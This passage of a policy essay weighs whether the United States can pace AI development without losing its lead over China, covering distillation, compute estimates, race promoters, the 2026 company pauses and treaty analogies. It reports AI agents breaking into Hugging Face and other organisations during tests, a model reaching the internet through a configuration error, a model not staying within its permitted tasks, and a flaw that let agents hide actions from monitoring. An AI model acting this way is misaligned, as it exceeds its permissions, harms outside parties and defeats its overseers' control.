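Delaying releases, by contrast, protects the lead. Suppose American companies keep developing at full speed but hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing, so Chinese companies start copying it six months later. The gap between the models on sale stays about the same, while the gap between the best Chinese model and the best unreleased American one could grow from 6.5 months to as much as 12.5. As ChinaTalk points out, though, this isn't pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. It also does little about accidents inside the companies, such as the July 2026 incident in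 which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test rather than after a public release.

Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought is more optimistic about limits on computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could therefore give up around 70% of its computing power and still keep pace. Parrack also argues that a steady pace may slow development little overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But his estimate compares individual companies, and the American advantage would be much smaller if China pooled its chips in a single project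 and the American companies could not do the same. Parrack considers this objection.

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on why China is about seven months behind instead of 13. If copying explains the difference, an American slowdown also slows China. If Chinese companies get more out of each chip, they will keep advancing when the Americans slow down. ChinaTalk rejects the second explanation because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements, and because Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. However, Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new design and denies that they came from distillation.

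The evidence on how much copying helps is thin. IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% (Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*). The result shows that distillation works, but a small model's test score is weak evidence of how many months copying gains a developer at the frontier.

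Estimates of the other quantities vary as well. Hindustan Times gives a gap of three to six months, which could almost double without distillation. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, not sixteen. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's rate implies about 11 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap may widen to nine months, but notes that one widely used index had just changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

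An average over many tests may also hide the gap in the skill that matters most. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese models are closest to American ones at writing software without help, which is the skill AI needs to improve itself and to attack computer systems.

The lead was probably growing by the end of 2026, whatever its size that autumn. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. An American rule that took effect on November 19 limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. IFP estimates, according to Mint, that such remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. At IFP's rate, losing both entirely would add almost three months to the lead. Tencent's president said the company would train its models more slowly, and Reuters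 reported that Zhipu's next model was late. Stockpiles and new middlemen will soften the effect for a while.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that American companies can keep their models secret. Parrack counts the risk of theft as a reason for pacing, since companies need time to improve their security.

### No lead may ever feel large enough

If a country can slow down only by as much as its lead, somebody has to decide how much lead is enough. Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before any pacing. When she asked how large it should be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She argues that the fear of China persists despite repeated measurements because people keep finding other advantages to worry about.

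China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which worries some people, but Qian says that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and that power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite worries about talented researchers going home. Qian also doubts that China has an advantage in data, since companies in both countries train their models on largely the same internet.

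Wanting a bigger lead is not irrational, because a country could spend each extra month on safety. But the lead adds no safety if officials are unwilling to give up any of it. A government could answer Qian by announcing in advance how many months it would give up, and for what. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that nobody has explained which capabilities a country must lead in, or how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. He calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", although he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

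### Who promotes the race

Many of the people who warn of losing to China gain from the warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the pattern to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read essay on beating China to AGI and soon afterwards started an investment fund that reportedly grew to over $1.5 billion. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) mentions a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

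Some of these people have also acted as though the race mattered less than they said. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Yet he pushed to loosen limits on foreign sales by the chipmaker Nvidia, as 80,000 Hours points out. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, described China as nanoseconds behind while asking for permission to sell it more chips. Anyone who believed a few months would decide the future should have been reluctant to supply the rival, though both men argued that such sales keep other countries dependent on American technology.

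None of this makes the claim false. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is close to ChinaTalk's, which supports the opposite policy. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. It also has an interest of its own, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded organisations that shaped the chip controls and once gave OpenAI $30 million. People who call for pacing may also have commercial motives, since rules that slow everybody down can protect the leading companies. Motives are a reason to check a claim against independent evidence. There is such evidence for the size of the lead, but hardly any for the claim that the winner would dominate.

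There is also some evidence against the view that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. The Astral Codex Ten article describes China's strategy as staying one or two years behind on models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. According to a source quoted in *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek might be working on self-driving cars today if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. This suggests that American progress created part of the competition, though it does not show that Chinese companies would stop now if American companies did.

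### The pauses of 2026

American companies held back in 2026, always after something had gone wrong. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company said on August 31 that it had halted some outside security tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

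OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on October 1 (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks.

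These episodes show that a company can stop while its rivals continue, but they are weak evidence about longer pauses. Eleven days is about 6% of a lead of six and a half months, so OpenAI risked very little of it. OpenAI also had a specific fault to fix and could tell when it was fixed. A year-long pause to learn how to control more capable systems would offer no comparable way to tell when the work was done, and competitors would have time to take customers and staff.

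OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. On October 22 two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

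Anthropic's rules show how competition can weaken a longer commitment. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy alone doesn't show whether the company would hold back if others did or just wants a respectable reason to continue.

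### Agreements without limits

The companies have agreed more readily on inspection than on speed. Soon after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, and its reported terms do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

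The American and Chinese governments also took a small step toward cooperation in September, when they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They could not agree on what to call the technology, so the American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Before the November summit, officials planned to use the talks to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

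After Trump and Xi met on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA reports that no written statement included this. Bessent also said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the American government had announced new chip rules, which China opposed. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

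So the countries can cooperate on narrow dangers while they compete on everything else. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, and it gives officials practice in dealing with each other. But neither government has offered to slow down, and none of these arrangements tests whether either would keep a promise to do so.

Amodei does not expect a broad limit on the pace of AI soon. As Kumari summarises his view, such a limit would tempt each side to cheat, so an agreement needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. Two Cold War agreements show what happens when these conditions are met and when they are not.

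### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a fair comparison for pacing because it restricted how countries developed a weapon without forbidding them to own it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of the three has carried out such a test since.

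Verification was fairly easy because instruments outside a country could pick up the fallout and shock waves from such explosions. Underground tests were harder to verify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out. The two superpowers kept to the limits that each could check, but continued developing weapons through more than a thousand underground tests.

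The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, using a civilian research organisation as partial cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992.

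AI shares features with both cases. Inspectors might be able to check a limit on computing power, since the largest data centres are hard to hide. Work on better training methods and distillation is more like biology, because the same people and equipment can be used for permitted and forbidden work. Embedded evaluators could see some of this work, but each government would have to open its most secret laboratories to people the other government trusts.

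When the Soviet Union cheated, the United States still had its nuclear weapons to protect it. A country that kept an unverified promise to slow down AI would have no such protection if the first side to build superintelligence really could disarm everybody else.
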